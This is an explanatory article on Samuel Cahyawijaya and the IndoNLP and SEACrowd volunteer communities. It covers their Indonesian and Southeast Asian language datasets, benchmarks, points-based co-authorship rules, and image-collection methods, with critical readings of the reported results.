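# Samuel Cahyawijaya and the IndoNLP research community

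## How IndoNLP began and who built it

IndoNLP is a volunteer research community that builds open datasets, benchmarks and language models for the languages of Indonesia. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language in text and speech. Samuel Cahyawijaya, an Indonesian computer scientist, started the community with colleagues who began working together in 2020. They released the benchmarks IndoNLU and IndoNLG, then NusaX, a collection of translated sentences in ten smaller languages. In 2022 they began NusaCrowd, a project to catalogue existing datasets and make them openly available. Cahyawijaya later helped start SEACrowd, a similar community for Southeast Asia.

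### Why the research lagged

In March 2022, the group gave its fullest account of the problem in *One Country, 700+ Languages*, a survey with twelve authors (Aji, Winata et al., 2022). Indonesia has 273 million people on 17,508 islands, and they speak more than 700 languages, roughly a tenth of the world's total. About 198 million speak Indonesian, the national language. The other languages are local, and include Javanese, with 84 million speakers, Sundanese, with 34 million, and 440 that the reference work Ethnologue lists as endangered.

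Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little data for training or testing language technology, however many people speak it. Javanese has about as many speakers as Italian, but by the survey's measurements in late 2021, Wikipedia had less than 50 MB of Javanese articles and more than 3 GB of Italian ones. Most of the smaller local languages had no Wikipedia, and other sources were hard to find because Indonesian news sites publish mostly in Indonesian.

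Indonesian scientists had worked for years on speech recognition, machine translation and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), but many made the shortage worse by never releasing their data. In *IndoNLU*, Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues (2020) had already complained that the available datasets were scattered and poorly documented, and that many studies came without code or a fixed test set, so nobody could reproduce the results.

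More text alone would not solve everything, because many local languages have no standard spelling and differ from one town to the next. To test this on Javanese, Aji and colleagues had native speakers translate 29 simple sentences into the everyday speech of western, central and eastern Java, then ran three programs that guess which language a text is in. The best program, CLD3, recognised 83% of the central sentences as Javanese but only 55% of the eastern ones. Each sentence accounts for more than three percentage points, so small differences between dialects are not meaningful. A gap this large does matter, because researchers use such programs to find local-language text on the web and would end up with too little eastern Javanese.

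Equipment was also scarce. The survey estimated that the entire computer science faculty of Indonesia's top university had fewer than ten GPUs, the processors used to train language models.

### Cahyawijaya and the first collaborators

Cahyawijaya came to this field through start-ups. According to his personal website, he earned a computer science degree from the Bandung Institute of Technology (ITB) in 2014 and spent the next three years working on a software-tools company and the non-profit foundation behind WeCare.id, a crowd-sourcing platform for healthcare. Between 2017 and 2019, he worked as a data scientist at UangTeman and Julo and as a senior research engineer at Prosa.ai, an Indonesian language-technology company. He then moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) for a research master's degree and stayed for a doctorate.

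The website stops at the end of 2023, when Cahyawijaya was in the third year of his doctorate. His next post appears to have been at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, because he and 16 others wrote the paper presenting its translation model, Command A Translate (Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues, 2025). His latest affiliation is SEACrowd, the only institution listed for him in April 2026 in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026).

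Cahyawijaya's earliest ties to the future group were in Bandung. Ayu Purwarianti worked at both ITB and Prosa.ai, and in 2018 she, Cahyawijaya and Arfinda Ilmania published a paper on sorting opinions in car reviews by the aspect of the car they discuss. Of the people named here, Purwarianti had the longest record in Indonesian NLP, including a question-answering system from 2007. She still gave both affiliations in 2021. Bryan Wilie was also at ITB in 2020, when IndoNLU listed him as first author, and had moved to HKUST by 2022.

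Genta Indra Winata was already at HKUST when IndoNLU appeared. He too had a link to Bandung through Masayu Leylia Khodra, an ITB researcher who published with him on topic classification in 2015 and later joined the IndoNLG team. Winata co-led IndoNLU and IndoNLG, had moved to Bloomberg by 2022, and was first author of NusaX. Pascale Fung of HKUST co-authored all three papers.

Alham Fikri Aji came from outside this circle, but its papers had used his work. IndoNLU split one of its datasets the way Aji and Kemal Kurniawan had proposed in 2018, and IndoNLG used an English–Indonesian translation benchmark Aji had helped build. He was at Amazon in early 2022 and soon afterwards at MBZUAI, a university for AI research in Abu Dhabi. In 2026 he listed both MBZUAI and SEACrowd as affiliations.

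Holy Lovenia joined later than the others and did not co-write any of the three early resource papers. In July 2022, she was one of five equal lead authors on *NusaCrowd* (Cahyawijaya, Aji and colleagues, 2022), which called for volunteers. When a later *NusaCrowd* paper (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2022) reported the results that December, she was second author and, like Cahyawijaya and Wilie, at HKUST.

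Fajri Koto and Rahmad Mahendra also belong in the core group. Koto, then at the University of Melbourne and later at MBZUAI, led a separate Indonesian benchmark in 2020. Mahendra, of Universitas Indonesia, co-authored IndoNLU, and two of its datasets came from his earlier work.

### From IndoNLU to NusaX

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. English and Chinese had several by 2020. IndoNLU was the first benchmark for understanding Indonesian. Its twelve tasks included detecting emotion in tweets, labelling parts of speech and finding the answer to a question in a news passage. Wilie, Karissa Vincentio of Universitas Multimedia Nusantara, Winata and Cahyawijaya shared equal credit for it. Their seven co-authors included staff from Prosa.ai and Gojek, the Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company.

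The team built IndoNLU mostly from existing datasets, divided them into standard training and test sets, and put up a public leaderboard. Purwarianti had co-written the source papers for six of the twelve datasets and Mahendra those for another two, so IndoNLU was largely the team's own earlier work in a form that outsiders could finally use. The datasets ranged from 450 sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another to more than 12,000 reviews and comments for sentiment analysis.

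The team compiled Indo4B, a new collection of about 3.6 billion words (23 GB) from web pages, news, Wikipedia, film subtitles and social media. They released everything except the tweets, which Twitter's rules did not allow them to share. They used Indo4B to train IndoBERT, a family of language models that learn by predicting hidden words in a text.

The best IndoBERT, an Indonesian-only model, averaged 88.43 out of 100 at classifying sentences, against 88.27 for XLM-R, a multilingual model. XLM-R was slightly ahead at labelling individual words. Wilie and colleagues, who reported these scores, concluded that Indonesian-only models beat multilingual ones "by a large margin" at classifying sentences, but the scores don't support this for the strongest models. IndoBERT's main advantage was efficiency, since it performed about as well as XLM-R with about 60% as many parameters, the adjustable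 numbers inside a model.

*IndoNLG* (Cahyawijaya, Winata and colleagues, 2021) moved from understanding text to producing it and added Javanese and Sundanese. Cahyawijaya was first author and one of six people with equal credit in a team of twelve from HKUST, ITB, Gojek, DeepMind and other institutions. The benchmark had six tasks: summarization, question answering, casual conversation, and translation between Indonesian and each of English, Javanese and Sundanese. No parallel text (the same sentences in two languages) existed for Indonesian and Sundanese, so the team aligned Bible translations verse by verse. It did the same for Indonesian and Javanese. Each pair yielded about 8,000 verses, which is enough to train and score a system, though one that does well on scripture may still fail on text messages.

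For training, the team extended Indo4B with Javanese and Sundanese text. The two languages still made up only about 1% of the words, so the team sampled them more often to raise their share to roughly 3%. It trained two models, IndoBART and IndoGPT, on the mixture. IndoBART scored 30.59 overall against 31.45 for mBART, a multilingual model more than four times its size, but ran almost four times faster on an ordinary processor.

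A follow-up experiment gave direct evidence that a lack of data had limited IndoBART's performance. The researchers collected more web text, which raised Javanese from 0.7% to 8.3% of the corpus, and retrained the model. Its score for translating Indonesian into Javanese rose from 26.06 to 33.14 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. The score for translating Javanese into Indonesian barely changed, from 34.20 to 34.53, so a model evidently needs far more Javanese text to generate the language than to translate from it.

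Other Indonesian researchers were building resources at the same time. Koto's 2020 benchmark, IndoLEM, covered seven tasks and came with its own model, one of two different models still called IndoBERT. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) released about 18,000 sentence pairs for testing whether one statement follows from another. IndoNLP now lists both among its own projects, although Cahyawijaya was an author of neither. The first paper on that list to bring together the leaders of all these efforts is *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022), so the community seems to have formed through several teams merging rather than one team growing.

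The survey recommended collecting parallel text between Indonesian and the local languages because many Indonesians speak both. Two months later, *NusaX* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022) provided such text for Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Minangkabau, Ngaju, Sundanese and Toba Batak. Seven of the paper's 14 authors contributed equally: Winata, Aji, Cahyawijaya, Mahendra, Koto, Ade Romadhony and Kurniawan.

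The team started from the Indonesian reviews and comments that IndoNLU used for sentiment analysis. They read the sentences, removed abuse and personal details, and drew 1,000 at random with a fixed mix of positive, negative and neutral. Indonesian sentences had an advantage over English ones because they mentioned restaurants, places and products already familiar to speakers of the local languages.

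Finding translators was harder because commercial crowd-work platforms did not support these languages. The researchers instead searched campus forums, a polyglot community and the forum of INACL, the Indonesian association for computational linguistics. Candidates translated three trial sentences, and other speakers of the same language said whether they could understand the translations. This also helped screen out dialects that were too far apart. The team hired 28 people, with at least two for each language. They included teachers, students, a farmer and the head of an Islamic boarding school. The translators worked in spreadsheets and kept in touch over WhatsApp. One printed the sheet, wrote the translations by hand and sent back a photograph.

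The translators had to keep the sentiment, the names and the full content of each sentence. At first they also had to preserve informal spelling, but the researchers dropped this rule because it produced unnatural results. For example, the Indonesian *kangeeeen* ("miss you", with the vowel drawn out) became an odd-looking *taragaaaak* in Minangkabau. The translators of each language then corrected one another's work. To test the reviewers, the team deleted words from 5% of the sentences and expected them to notice and fix the errors.

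The authors examined 100 corrected sentences in each of the three languages they spoke. They found three major rewrites in Balinese, one in Javanese and none in Sundanese. In 55 of the Sundanese sentences, however, the reviewer had replaced Indonesian words that the translator had left in. For the other seven languages, quality depends on the hired speakers, who declared their own fluency.

NusaX contains word lists and 12,000 sentences, a thousand in each of twelve languages, including Indonesian and English. The dataset is small for each language, and all the sentences come from reviews and online comments, but it was enough to expose a limit of the group's earlier models. On Acehnese, Buginese and Toba Batak, logistic regression, a simple statistical method with no pretraining, classified sentiment better than either IndoBERT or XLM-R. Buginese and Toba Batak share little vocabulary with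 Indonesian, so pretraining on billions of Indonesian words helps little with them. For other languages, training on related languages did help. XLM-R averaged 80.03 when the researchers trained it on every language except the one under test, and 80.04 when they trained it on the test language itself.

### What kind of body it is

IndoNLP describes itself as "an independent global effort" of individuals and volunteers from universities and industry. It names 13 initial contributors, including Cahyawijaya, Winata, Wilie, Aji, Koto and Mahendra. The contributors' employers at the time included Telkom University, Universitas Indonesia, Amazon, Bloomberg and Google Research. Cahyawijaya also describes the founding as a group effort, writing that "we started" it with research colleagues.

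The IndoNLP name is newer than the group's work. IndoNLU and IndoNLG first appeared under the label IndoBenchmark, and NusaX came out under the IndoNLP name in 2022. The usual starting date of 2020 is therefore the date of the first joint paper, as the founders left no dated record of founding the group.

IndoNLP's membership is loosely defined. Neither Purwarianti nor Lovenia is on the list of initial contributors, although Purwarianti is linked to the six datasets behind IndoNLU. Both signed the July 2022 call for NusaCrowd, which gave "IndoNLP" as the affiliation of all eleven authors. Anyone can ask to join IndoNLP on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The site labels the group "non-profit", but this is a site category and does not establish that IndoNLP is a registered organisation.

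The NusaX translators were hired workers rather than volunteers, and the paper attributes its limit of ten languages to cost as well as a shortage of speakers. Part of the money came from Kata.ai, an Indonesian AI company that employed one of the paper's authors, and part from Hong Kong's doctoral fellowship scheme. IndoNLU acknowledges no funder, although the largest IndoBERT took about 120 hours to train on Google's specialised processors. IndoNLP lists its contributors and projects but no officers, budget or membership rules, and it does not explain who chooses the next project or settles disagreements.

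## How NusaCrowd turned volunteer work into shared data and authorship

For NusaCrowd, IndoNLP's members wrote down exactly what a volunteer had to do to earn credit. The project opened on 25 June 2022. Its name joins "crowd" to *Nusantara*, an old Javanese term for the territories of the Majapahit empire. The organisers wanted to catalogue datasets and let researchers load them with a line or two of code. They offered co-authorship of the resulting paper to anyone who earned ten points by contributing. Volunteers had until 2 October to submit data and code, and the organisers set aside the following weeks for experiments, writing and a final count of the points.

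### From an online form to a working dataset

A volunteer who knew of a public dataset filled in an online form. The answers formed a datasheet listing the dataset's name, web address, related publication, tasks and licence. An NLP specialist reviewed the datasheet and, if it passed, added it to NusaCatalogue, the project's searchable website. The project then posted a request for a dataloader, a short program that fetches the dataset and puts it into a common format.

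Any volunteer could claim that request on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The organisers supplied a template, working examples and an automatic test. They had sorted 36 types of task into 13 schemas, or standard layouts. In the schema for classifying text, for example, every entry has an identifier, the text and a label, so code written for one sentiment dataset also works on another. In the fourth stage, the project's maintainers read the new program and asked for corrections. The program joined the shared collection once two maintainers approved it.

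NusaCrowd's dataloaders download files from their original hosts, and NusaCrowd keeps no copy. The owner and licence of each dataset stay the same. Researchers could therefore take part without handing anything over to the group, though a loader will fail if the original host removes the files. Some licences remain unclear, so anyone can download those datasets without knowing what their owners permit. On its GitHub page, NusaCrowd told volunteers to enter "Unknown" when they could find no licence, and the published list has that entry for several datasets, including a collection of 22,630 court decisions.

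The reviewers also recorded how each dataset was made and whether it was in the stated language. They found that people had written, labelled or checked about 90% of the datasets. Cahyawijaya and colleagues took this as a sign of high quality, but the figure doesn't measure how accurate that work was.

The language check was weaker. On the Javanese datasets, three language-identification programs ranked Javanese first only 28% to 49% of the time. The researchers relied instead on whether the correct language was among a program's top three results, which raised the figures to 69% and 79% for the two programs that returned three. These programs often fail to recognize Javanese, and several of the datasets mix it with Indonesian, so the scores don't show whether the labels are correct. For languages the programs did not cover, reviewers read samples.

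### The projects behind the model

In their July 2022 call for volunteers, Cahyawijaya and colleagues cited eight papers from earlier open collaborations as inspiration. Two came from Masakhane, a community working on machine translation for African languages. Another described Masader, a catalogue of Arabic datasets that the team used as the model for NusaCatalogue. Cahyawijaya had contributed to two of the projects: NL-Augmenter, a collection of programs that alter text to test or train language models, and BigBIO, a library of biomedical datasets. He was also one of hundreds of co-authors on BLOOM, an open multilingual language model that the NusaCrowd paper later cited as an example of large-scale collaboration.

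Other organisers had similar experience. Winata and Wilie had worked on NL-Augmenter, and Aji had helped catalogue language data for BigScience, the research workshop that produced BLOOM. Aji and Winata were also BLOOM authors.

BigBIO is the closest precedent. For a two-week event in April 2022, it asked volunteers to write standardized loaders for a list of biomedical datasets and guaranteed authorship to anyone who completed three. After two more weeks of wrapping up, 48 participants had produced loaders for 126 datasets (Weber, Altay and colleagues, 2022). Cahyawijaya was in the second of the paper's two groups of equal contributors. None of the other ten people who signed the NusaCrowd call was a BigBIO author.

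NusaCrowd opened ten weeks after the official end of the BigBIO event. It used the same kind of loader, similar schemas and automatic tests, and its GitHub page repeated BigBIO's sentence "Our goal is to be inclusive with credit!" Cahyawijaya was probably the link between the two, although BigBIO's instructions were public and anyone could have adapted them.

NusaCrowd's organisers made two main changes, replacing the count of loaders with a points system and rewarding people for finding data and persuading its owners to release it.

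### How the points worked

Cahyawijaya and colleagues set the following scores in July 2022. SEACrowd later adopted different ones.

| Contribution | Points |
|---|---|
| Datasheet for a public dataset | 2 |
| Bonus for Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau | 2 |
| Bonus for any other local language | 3 |
| Bonus for a rare task | 2 |
| Bonus for speech or images | 2 |
| Penalty for data that nobody checked by hand | Half off |
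| Dataloader | Usually 3 |
| Listing a paper whose dataset is private | 1 |
| Releasing one's own private dataset | 3, plus the datasheet's points |

Any task counted as rare except machine translation, language modelling, sentiment analysis and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). The penalty applied to text copied from the web, labelled by a program or translated by machine without human checking.

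A datasheet for a public Balinese speech-recognition dataset with human-checked transcripts would earn 9 points: 2 for the datasheet, 3 for Balinese, 2 for a rare task and 2 for speech. Authorship takes 10 points, and a volunteer who also wrote the dataloader would have 12. A datasheet for an Indonesian sentiment dataset that was machine-translated from English and never checked would earn 1 point, because it gets no bonus and its 2 points are halved.

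NusaCrowd told volunteers on its GitHub page that proposing one or two datasets was generally enough for co-authorship. Under the published scores, a single datasheet for a public dataset earned at most 9 points, short of the 10 required. Two Balinese sentiment datasets would earn exactly 10, but two in Javanese would earn 8 and two in Indonesian only 4. Someone who submitted only checked Indonesian sentiment datasets would have needed five. About three-quarters of the datasets NusaCrowd eventually gathered were Indonesian text, so this guidance was too optimistic for the most common kind of data.

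It holds up better for volunteers who did more than fill in the form. A volunteer who contributed two Indonesian sentiment datasets with their loaders would earn 10 points. A researcher who released a private Balinese speech dataset would earn 12 without writing any code. A volunteer who only wrote loaders would usually need four to qualify for authorship, one more than BigBIO had required.

Volunteers earned more points for rare data than for programming. A datasheet for Balinese speech was worth three times as much as a loader, although a loader took coding, testing and two rounds of approval. This made sense if the main difficulty was learning that the data existed, but a volunteer who happened to know of two unusual datasets could qualify with far less work than a programmer.

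### What the volunteers gathered

By the time the results paper appeared in 2023 in the Findings of the ACL, a companion volume to the field's main conference, NusaCrowd had 137 datasheets and 118 dataloaders. The remaining 19 datasets were in the catalogue but had no standard loader. The paper had 48 authors, 37 of whom had not signed the original call. Seven gave their affiliation as "independent researcher".

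Most of the datasets were already public, so NusaCrowd mainly made them easier to find and use. It also opened 14 that had been private. Seven of these were Indonesian and local-language speech collections that Sakriani Sakti and colleagues had described in publications going back to 2004. The others included Sundanese text with grammatical labels, sentiment data in Karo Batak, and a translation collection covering Javanese, Madurese, Buginese and several other languages. Twelve of the 14 came from researchers who became co-authors of the NusaCrowd paper, among them Sakti, Herry Sujaini and Arie Ardiyanti Suryani. The offer of authorship may have helped persuade them, although nobody has published a comparison with requests made without it.

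When the project began, the organisers knew of no study that explained why Indonesian researchers kept data private. They suspected that some were not used to sharing, some had to follow university or funding rules, and others regarded the data as their property. They planned to ask authors directly. SEACrowd (2023) later reported that the earlier project had found that authors had often never considered releasing their data. It gave no figures, but if this is right, polite requests may achieve a good deal without any change in university policy.

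The count of 19 languages is slightly high. Cahyawijaya and colleagues note that two of them, Tok Pisin and Tetun Dili, belong to neighbouring Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste. A third entry, "Batak", is a group of languages, two of which also appear separately in the list.

### What pooling the data made possible

The team used part of the collection to build three benchmarks. NusaNLU tests whether models can understand text in 12 languages, and NusaNLG tests whether they can translate and summarize it. Both tested models "zero-shot", meaning without training on examples of the task. The results were poor for local languages. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, averaged a BLEU score of less than 3 when translating between Indonesian and the local languages in either direction, compared with about 6 from English into Indonesian.

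After researchers trained XLM-R to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it did about as well on language understanding as the much larger BLOOMZ. This was useful to Indonesian universities with few GPUs. The scores for individual languages need caution because some rows of the appendix table are probably out of order. The table shows BLOOMZ classifying sentiment correctly 67% of the time in Buginese and only 49% in English, which contradicts the paper's statement that all models did better in English and Indonesian.

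The third benchmark, NusaASR, was the strongest evidence that gathering scattered data was worthwhile. It combined 17 speech-recognition datasets in eight languages. Ten came from the speech collections that Sakti and colleagues had just released, so most of the benchmark would not have existed without the effort to open private data.

The researchers started from wav2vec 2.0, a model with about 300 million parameters that had learned general patterns from unlabelled speech in many languages. They trained it on transcribed recordings in three ways and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words for every 100 words spoken. A very bad transcript can score above 100.

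| Training data | Balinese | Javanese | Sundanese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset at a time | 71.99 | 85.78 | 83.01 | 12.51 |
| All datasets in the same language | Not tested | 46.97 | 40.42 | 4.20 |
| All 17 datasets in eight languages | 16.73 | 18.57 | 13.93 | 8.05 |

For Balinese, the average error rate over two datasets fell from 71.99 to 16.73 when the team trained one model on all the languages together. On the first dataset, the rate fell from 43.98 to 12.21. On the second, the model trained on that dataset alone learned nothing usable and had an error rate of 100, which joint training reduced to 21.24. Part of the large average improvement therefore came from replacing a model that had failed completely.

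The joint model also had both Balinese datasets to learn from, whereas each separate model had only one, so the Balinese figures alone cannot show how much of the gain came from other languages. For Javanese and Sundanese, the team also tested combining the datasets within each language before adding other languages. Combining the Javanese datasets cut the error rate from 85.78 to 46.97, and adding the other languages cut it to 18.57. Sundanese followed the same pattern, so related languages did help.

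Pooling raised the error rate for Indonesian, which had the most data, compared with training on Indonesian alone. It also lowered the Balinese error rate by less, from 28.74 to 21.05, when the researchers started with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that others had already trained on transcribed Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

The team also tested the small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Cahyawijaya and colleagues wrote that joint training gave the best results for all the models, but their appendix reports a higher average error rate for Whisper after joint training (59.54) than after training on one dataset at a time (49.44). The 2022 finding is therefore narrower than they suggested. Pooling the datasets greatly helped a model not previously trained on transcribed speech, especially in languages with little data.

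### Does ten points make someone an author?

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expects every author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept responsibility for the work. Many journals outside medicine also follow these criteria. Gathering data can satisfy the first criterion, but not the other three.

A volunteer could reach NusaCrowd's published threshold of ten points by listing ten papers with private datasets, or by filling in two forms about Balinese text. The rules did not require volunteers to help design the experiments or read a draft. Contributors may have done so anyway, but their points would not reflect it.

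The organisers defended the system as fair and open. They published the rules before most of the work began, updated a public table of everyone's points each week, and promised to release the final table with the paper. They also marked six of the 48 people as main authors: Cahyawijaya, Lovenia, Aji, Winata, Wilie and Koto. This lets readers see who led the work, which many long author lists do not show.

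Any volunteer could check the scores and question them, which is a good answer to the charge of favouritism but a weaker one to the charge that the threshold for authorship was too low. The author list does not separate someone who sent in two datasheets from someone who wrote many loaders, and "author" implies responsibility for the whole paper. The organisers also had some discretion, since they could award points for other kinds of help after an open discussion.

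Naming fewer people as authors and listing the other contributors below them would have been closer to the usual standard, but it would probably have attracted fewer volunteers, because an acknowledgement counts for little in an academic career. The people most likely to lose out would have been those who had spent years recording or labelling local languages and had seen others get the credit for models. NusaCrowd depended on these people, so the low threshold for authorship was a reasonable compromise, as long as readers do not treat all 48 names as evidence of equal work.

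### What the collection still lacked

Bonus points could bring out hidden datasets but could not fill gaps where nobody had collected data. NusaCrowd covered fewer than 20 of Indonesia's 700 or more languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledged that the collection leaned heavily towards translation, sentiment analysis, abusive language and speech recognition, and that the same few research groups had done most of the speech work. Most of the text came from social media, news and other general sources, with little from medicine, law, finance or education. All the image-text datasets were translated from English, so they recorded little of Indonesian life.

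The team had also run experiments on only about 40 of the 137 datasets. When Weber and colleagues began using BigBIO's datasets in experiments, they found a significant number of errors in loaders that had already passed review. NusaCrowd's loaders went through similar checks, so any never used in an experiment may contain similar errors.

### Cahyawijaya's part

Cahyawijaya was listed first among the five equal contributors to the call and first among the six main authors on the results paper. Given this and his earlier work on BigBIO, he can be described as one of NusaCrowd's leaders, and he probably brought over much of its method from there. The call gave Aji, Lovenia, Winata and Wilie the same credit, so the evidence does not support calling him its sole founder.

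RepositoryStats' *nusa crowd* page counts 161 accepted contributions to NusaCrowd's code and one formal release, in July 2023, but does not break the work down by person. Cahyawijaya displays the project prominently on his GitHub profile, which shows his association with it but not how much of the code he wrote.

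## How the model was extended to Southeast Asia

SEACrowd opened to volunteers on 1 November 2023, thirteen months after NusaCrowd stopped accepting data and code. Its first project ran until 15 June 2024 and applied NusaCrowd's method to the 11 countries of Southeast Asia, a region with 671 million people and about 1,300 indigenous languages. Cahyawijaya calls himself "one of the initiators". Lovenia was first author and Mahendra second author on the paper that reported the results.

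### The first project

Volunteers had the same four tasks as in NusaCrowd: submitting datasheets, writing dataloaders, listing papers with private data and releasing private data of their own. SEACrowd said on its GitHub page that its team would contact the researchers behind the private datasets and negotiate. Volunteers who claimed a dataloader and then did nothing for two weeks got a reminder.

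SEACrowd required 20 points for co-authorship, and its organisers promised to order the author list by each person's total. NusaCrowd had required ten, but the two projects scored tasks differently, so the higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean more work. Points don't fully explain the order of the author list. Of the 22 people it marks as major contributors, 14 come first and eight come last, including Aji, Winata, Koto and, in final place, Cahyawijaya. The organisers probably reserved the end of the list for senior researchers, as is common in the field.

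| | NusaCrowd | SEACrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | 137 | 498 |
| Dataloaders | 118 | 399 |
| Languages | 19 | 980 |
| Private datasets opened | 14 | 3 |
| Authors of the results paper | 48 | 61 |

SEACrowd's counts of its contributors do not match. Its project page gives "86 co-authors and 23 contributors", while its GitHub page gives 86 contributors in total. The paper has 61 authors, and its acknowledgements list another 23 people, including Bryan Wilie, for a total of 84. Most likely, 86 was the total and was mislabelled on the project page as the number of co-authors, though this leaves two people unaccounted for.

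The 980 languages are about three-quarters of the 1,308 that the organisers counted in the region. However, *SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) reported that more than 700 of them had only one or two datasets, typically word lists or unlabelled text. Only 23 languages had 20 or more. Sentiment data existed for 22 languages, and about 90% of the region's indigenous languages had no speech or image data. For most languages in the catalogue, there is often too little data to build or test anything useful.

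SEACrowd opened only three private datasets, far fewer than NusaCrowd, although its catalogue was more than three times as large. This weakens SEACrowd's explanation that researchers had often never thought of releasing their data. If that were the main obstacle, requests across 11 countries should have produced more. NusaCrowd had relied heavily on the speech collections of Sakti and colleagues. The organisers may have had fewer such contacts outside Indonesia, or NusaCrowd may already have reached the most willing owners. It is hard to tell without knowing how many owners SEACrowd approached.

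The catalogue also revealed a shortage of culturally relevant data. Lovenia and colleagues examined the sources of 259 parts of datasets they used to test AI models. About 70% lacked cultural relevance, many because they were machine translations from English. Roughly 20% came from local news, social media and similar sources, and only 10% came from work designed to capture local culture. Better indexing could not fix this shortage, so SEACrowd's next project set out to collect new data.

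### A community with officers

Unlike IndoNLP, SEACrowd names its officers, a core team of 17 people with set roles. Lovenia is its lead, and Aji heads research steering, which also includes Cahyawijaya, Koto and Jennifer Santoso. Jan Christian Blaise Cruz heads communications, where Winata also works. The team also has a secretary, a treasurer (Frederikus Hudi) and a head of funding (Onno Kampman).

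The researchers' affiliations reflect the change. On the 2024 paper, seven researchers, including Lovenia and Cahyawijaya, listed IndoNLP as an affiliation, and none listed SEACrowd. The community's newest paper as of April 2026 lists SEACrowd but no longer lists IndoNLP.

SEACrowd's members also started SIGSEA, a special interest group on Southeast Asian language technology within the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. The ACL approved it in November 2024, with Lovenia as president and Koto as secretary. According to its *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), SIGSEA had 226 members and a 13-person advisory board that included Cahyawijaya. The second edition of SIGSEA's regional workshop, held in Abu Dhabi in 2025, received 20 submissions.

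Under SIGSEA's *Constitution of the ACL Special Interest Group*, anyone interested can join, and members elect the president and secretary for terms of up to three years. Candidates must belong to the ACL and be nominated by two members. IndoNLP lacked formal rules like these, but they apply only to SIGSEA and don't cover how SEACrowd's lead or research projects are chosen. SIGSEA planned its first election for November 2025. SEACrowd's team list shows Lovenia and Koto in the two posts, but it is undated, so it is unclear whether the election changed who holds them.

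Much of the known support comes from Singapore. The country's National Research Foundation helped fund the 2024 paper through AI Singapore, the national AI programme, and later supported both of SEACrowd's image papers. Five of the 2024 paper's 61 authors worked at AI Singapore, including Lovenia, who was a senior research engineer there and now works for SEACrowd. Hong Kong doctoral fellowships also contributed. Cohere, where Cahyawijaya was by then, gave grants through its research arm for testing its own model, Command-R.

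The image project's second phase relied on backers as well as volunteers. Oracle and AI Singapore provided computing power, and Google gave cloud credits for translating data. The acknowledgements don't list amounts, so they don't show how much SEACrowd depends on any one backer.

### Three ways to collect pictures

SEACrowd began the SEA-VL project in October 2024 to build image datasets and models that recognise Southeast Asian food, places and customs. "VL" stands for "vision-language", which describes systems that handle pictures and text together. In the first phase, *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia et al., 2025) compared three ways of obtaining suitable pictures. Cahyawijaya was the first of the paper's 92 authors and one of its four main contributors, with Lovenia, Joel Moniz and Tack Hwa Wong.

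For the crowdsourced set, volunteers submitted photographs they had taken themselves, with captions in English and their native language, and had to blur faces and number plates. At least two other people, who had passed a screening test, checked each picture's quality, caption and cultural relevance. A third person checked it when the first two disagreed too much. Contributors and checkers needed 200 points to become authors.

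For the crawled set, the team filtered two existing collections of web image links, LAION and COYO. About 1.28 billion of the images were still available. A program converted each image into a list of numbers and calculated its average similarity to a reference set of Southeast Asian images from two tests of image understanding, CVQA and SEA-VQA. People then rated sample images at five levels of similarity, and the team chose a cut-off at which they judged about 85% of the images relevant. This left 1.72 million images, or 1.27 million after a second program removed apparent duplicates.

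The third method used four image generators to produce pictures of regional dishes, landmarks and traditions. Human judges scored the pictures from 1 to 3 for correctness and naturalness.

| Method | Time | Images kept | Judged relevant | Caption correctness (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | 85 days | About 8,000 of 10,000 | 90% before checking | 2.94 |
| Filtering web images | 4 days | About 1.27 million | 85–90% | 2.42, with machine-written captions |
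| Generating images | Not reported | None | 9–22% | Not tested |

The best image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored 1.42 for depicting food correctly and 1.38 for traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. The team left all generated images out of the dataset because of their errors and restrictive licences. The team tested models available in early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

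Cahyawijaya and colleagues recommended filtered web images for training and crowdsourced ones for difficult tests, where accuracy matters more than volume. The figures support this advice. However, the reported total of 1.28 million "culturally relevant" images includes the 15% or so that raters would be expected to reject, so the number of relevant images is probably nearer 1.1 million. The raters' samples came from COYO and two smaller collections, and nobody had checked whether their 85% acceptance rate also applied to LAION. The paper also gives the number of crawled images as about 495,000, which does not fit the total.

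The removal of duplicates was also inaccurate. When people checked 50 pairs that the chosen program had identified as duplicates, only about 49% actually were. Another program reached 59% but was more than five times slower. The team chose the faster program, and probably discarded many distinct pictures as a result.

Crowdsourcing brought in far more photographs from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos or Cambodia. Cahyawijaya and colleagues attributed this to differences in population, infrastructure and closeness to the project's founders, who had recruited largely through social media, mailing lists and their own contacts. The imbalance remained even though the points system favoured countries with fewer contributors.

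### Points by country

The second phase opened on 8 May 2025 and took public contributions for six months. SEACrowd's *SEA-VL Phase 2* lists the points for each picture, which depended on the country whose culture it showed. Pictures of Indonesian, Singaporean or Philippine culture earned half a point each, and those from Thailand, Malaysia or Vietnam earned one. Pictures from Brunei, Timor-Leste, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar earned three. Checking a picture from any country earned one point. Co-authorship now required 300 points, so a volunteer who only submitted pictures needed 600 from Indonesia or 100 from Laos.

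SEACrowd wanted people from the less represented countries to reach the threshold faster, but the bonus depended on the culture in the picture, and contributors did not have to live in the country. A visitor with 100 good photographs of Laos could qualify as quickly as someone who had grown up there, so the scale was better suited to balancing the images than the contributors.

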